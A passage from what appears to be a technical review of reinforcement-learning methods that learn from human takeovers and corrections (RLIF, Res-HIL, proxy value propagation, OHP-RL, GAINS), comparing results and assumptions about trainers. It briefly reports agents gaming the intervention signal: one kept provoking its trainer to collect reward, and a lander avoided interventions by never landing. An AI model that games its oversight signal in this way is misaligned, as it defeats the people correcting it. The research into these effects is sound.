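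This accuracy can be a drawback if left looks poor only because the car has hardly tried it, since the low value may discourage the car from approaching the junction and finding out. The designer could instead let a′ be the action with the highest Q_task, which gives 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, but that value would be based on a choice the car will not make. Determining which is better requires an experiment.

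The bonus's effect also depends on the task network's guess at the value of an action that the car may never have taken. If the guess is far too low, adding b will not make the car try the action. Carrying out the suggestion a few times would replace the guess with an estimate based on experience. The most similar agent that has been tested is Arakawa and colleagues', which also kept a person's scores out of its Q-values and combined the two only when it chose an action. A trial of the new version should include a group of cars with the same bonus and a single network.

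### Penalising what came before the takeover

A takeover also implies that something had already gone wrong. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots with takeovers as the only source of reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Bootstrapping helps here because it spreads the penalty back to the decisions that led to the trouble, so the robot learns to avoid it.

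RLIF does not require the trainer to perform the task well. In a simulated hopping task where a good policy scores 100, a robot trained with RLIF scored 108 even though its trainer scored about 15. HG-DAgger, which copies the trainer, reached 25. With a person supervising a real arm, RLIF took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg and succeeded in every test. It also unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

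The timing has to be good, though. The simulated trainers acted badly but used a separate and often much better estimate of values to decide when to step in. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, this changed the results greatly:

| Trainer's own level | Takeovers timed by value | Takeovers at random times |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88% | 43% |
| About 40% | 81% | 34% |
| About 10% | 64% | 28% |

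People tend to wait until progress stalls, so their timing is less informative than that of these programs. In the user test for Q-OIL, RLIF did not learn within the allotted steps.

Even perfectly timed interventions may not teach an agent the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid every intervention by staying away from the ground, so the craft never landed. The researchers proved that, unless the supervisor's choices are very informative, many different policies avoid intervention equally well, and the penalty does not favour the ones that do the task. Delaying each intervention made RLIF perform even worse.

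The proposed remedy, RIFT, starts from an existing policy and penalises departures from it, so the agent learns to avoid intervention in a way that resembles its existing behaviour. The agent landed the craft and handled delays. RIFT helps only if the starting policy contains useful information about the task, and the tests used only simulated supervisors.

A task reward can fill the same gap. When Zhang and colleagues ran RLIF in its original form on a cabinet-opening task, its performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 steps, but a version with a reward for success did not show this drop. For a car that already has a reward function, the penalty would add to the goal rather than be the whole of it.

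Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, combined the two and kept the penalty small. Success earns 10 and failure −2. The three steps before a takeover lose

0.05 × 0.6^i, for i = 0, 1, 2

which is 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the penalties can never exceed 0.2, or 2% of the reward for success. A nervous trainer who steps in ten times cannot make the robot give up on the task.

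Res-HIL learns corrections to a frozen policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. After ten minutes of training, it succeeded in 50–100% of attempts across five real tasks, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 0–90%. By the end of training, the two had almost the same success rate at inserting pegs. HIL-SERL never learned to route a cable, but Res-HIL succeeded at this in 88% of attempts with two cameras and 100% with three.

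The penalty accounts for only part of this. On the easiest task, Res-HIL reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed help. Without the objective that imitates the trainer's actions, it reached only 20%. The penalty also covers less than half a second at seven steps a second, so it would miss the mistake if the trainer took longer than that to react.

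A penalty would suit Chen and Hickey's setting in one respect. When the trainer suggests left and the car goes forward, the program could lower the reward for that real transition and would not have to invent an outcome for left. The car would learn that forward was wrong, but not which of the other actions was right.

### Labelling or comparing the two actions

At the start of a takeover, the program knows both what the trainer did and what the agent was about to do. Peng and colleagues' method, proxy value propagation, assigns values to the two actions directly. It trains the network to give the trainer's action a value of 1 and the rejected action a value of −1, by reducing

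(Q(s, trainer's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, rejected action) + 1)²

It then spreads these values to other states by ordinary bootstrapping with all rewards set to zero. Half of each batch comes from takeovers.

A label sets the value directly, so a label of 1 stays at 1 no matter how long the trainer remains in control. A reward of 1 at every step of an endless takeover adds up to 100 when γ = 0.99, which is why the agent in the preliminary experiment kept provoking its trainer.

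In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, a car trained with the method reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, of which a person controlled about 14,600. The algorithm it builds on reached 70% after a million steps with the simulator's own reward. Without bootstrapping, which spreads the labels, the method's success rate fell to 22%. Peng and colleagues report results from the best network saved during each run, which tends to overstate performance, and they repeated most of the human experiments only a few times.

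They also built a version on a deep Q-network. It learned to cross two rooms joined by a door in a small grid world, a task at which the plain network failed. This version took no random actions, because trainers found jittery behaviour exhausting to watch and correct. Chen and Hickey's car still chose actions at random 5% of the time.

Labels need only a state and two actions, which a suggestion supplies. However, they do not combine easily with a task reward, because a label of 1 can be far below the value of ordinary driving. Adding the simulator's reward to the driving experiment lowered the success rate from 86% to 76%. The method also cannot detect a bad correction, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions damage learning.

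Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat the takeover as a comparison instead. The robot learns from the task's reward as usual, and an extra objective moves its action closer to the trainer's and further from the rejected one. A learned "gate" sets the strength of this pull in each state. Its target in takeover states is

σ(Q(s, trainer's action) − Q(s, policy's current action))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the target is 0.5, and it falls as the policy overtakes the trainer. In states without a takeover, training pushes the gate towards 0.

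On three real tasks, OHP-RL ended with the following success rates:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI (partly imitates takeovers) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Proxy value propagation, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |

The modified version of proxy value propagation labeled the first step of each takeover 0.1, so it does not fully test the original.

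Distinguishing takeover states from others seems to matter more than the gate's comparison between trainer and policy. With a constant strength of 0.5, success on the bell task fell to 76%. When the gate learned towards 0.5 in takeover states and 0 elsewhere, success stayed at 100%, although the robot was slower. The critic can also adjust the pull only within a limited range. With a reward of 1 for success, task values lie between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, apart from a small allowance for random exploration.

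OHP-RL worked fairly well with rough corrections. When the trainer moved the robot to a safe area instead of showing it the next useful movement, OHP-RL's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while SILRI's fell from 66% to 30%. Mo and colleagues found that longer tasks were harder to learn. Their objective also uses the distance between movements, which has no meaning for forward, left and right. A deep Q-network could use the gate to weight the margin loss from DQfD instead, but that combination is untested.

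### Learning the spread of returns

If a trainer steps in at different moments in the same situation, the same action is penalized only some of the time. An ordinary critic learns only the average return, while GAINS, which Zhang and colleagues designed for inconsistent timing, learns the distribution of possible returns. Its reward is +10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or the step before a takeover.

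GAINS has two critics, each of which outputs 25 quantiles, estimates ranging from the worst likely return to the best. It discards the two highest estimates when computing its targets, to counter overestimation. To choose an action, it samples several candidates and picks the one with the highest average over the lower part of the range.

Suppose one action always returns 8, and another returns 10 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 8.9, but it averages only 7.8 over the worst half of its outcomes, so GAINS would choose the first. If GAINS averaged the worst 70% instead, the second action would score 8.4 and be chosen. The designer has to set this threshold, and Zhang and colleagues used 50% for two of their simulated tasks and 70% for the other two.

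On a task where a robot pushes three boxes into place, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts, 44 percentage points more than RLIF with an added success reward. On two easier tasks, a method that largely imitates good actions did about as well. GAINS also passed 90% within an hour on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB stick.

In the simulated tests, people decided when to step in but trained programs supplied the corrections, so we can learn little from them about poor corrections. Choosing actions without the caution lowered success with the boxes by 13% and led to an average of 28 more safety violations. Success fell more, by 31%, with a return to a standard error measure, which limits how strongly a rare success can change the network.

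GAINS controls the gripper with a deep Q-network that receives the same penalty before takeovers. Of these methods, it comes closest to penalising a deep Q-network on a real robot, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that part separately. The network also learns ordinary values without the spread.

### What each method assumes about the trainer

These results do not establish a ranking, because each method performed best in its own study, with different tasks, trainers and time limits. No study compares Q-OIL with Res-HIL, OHP-RL or GAINS. A designer can choose more safely by considering which assumptions a particular trainer is likely to meet.

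| Method | When the trainer steps in | What the trainer does | Likely result if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-OIL | Where the robot needs help | Usually leads in a useful direction | The robot keeps preferring slightly worse actions, and imitates poor ones |
| RLIF | Soon after bad actions, and rarely after good ones | Can be poor | The robot avoids takeovers without doing the task |
| Res-HIL | Within three steps of the mistake | Is good enough to imitate | The penalty lands on innocent steps, or the robot copies bad corrections |
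| Proxy value propagation | Whenever the agent acts badly, so that not stepping in means approval | Is always what the agent should do | Bad actions get the highest values |
| OHP-RL | When the robot's action is worse than the trainer's | Beats the rejected action, even if it is not the best | The robot moves towards a worse action, and the gate only weakens the pull |
| GAINS | At inconsistent moments, but more often when there is real risk | Can be poor | The robot avoids good actions that happen to worry the trainer |
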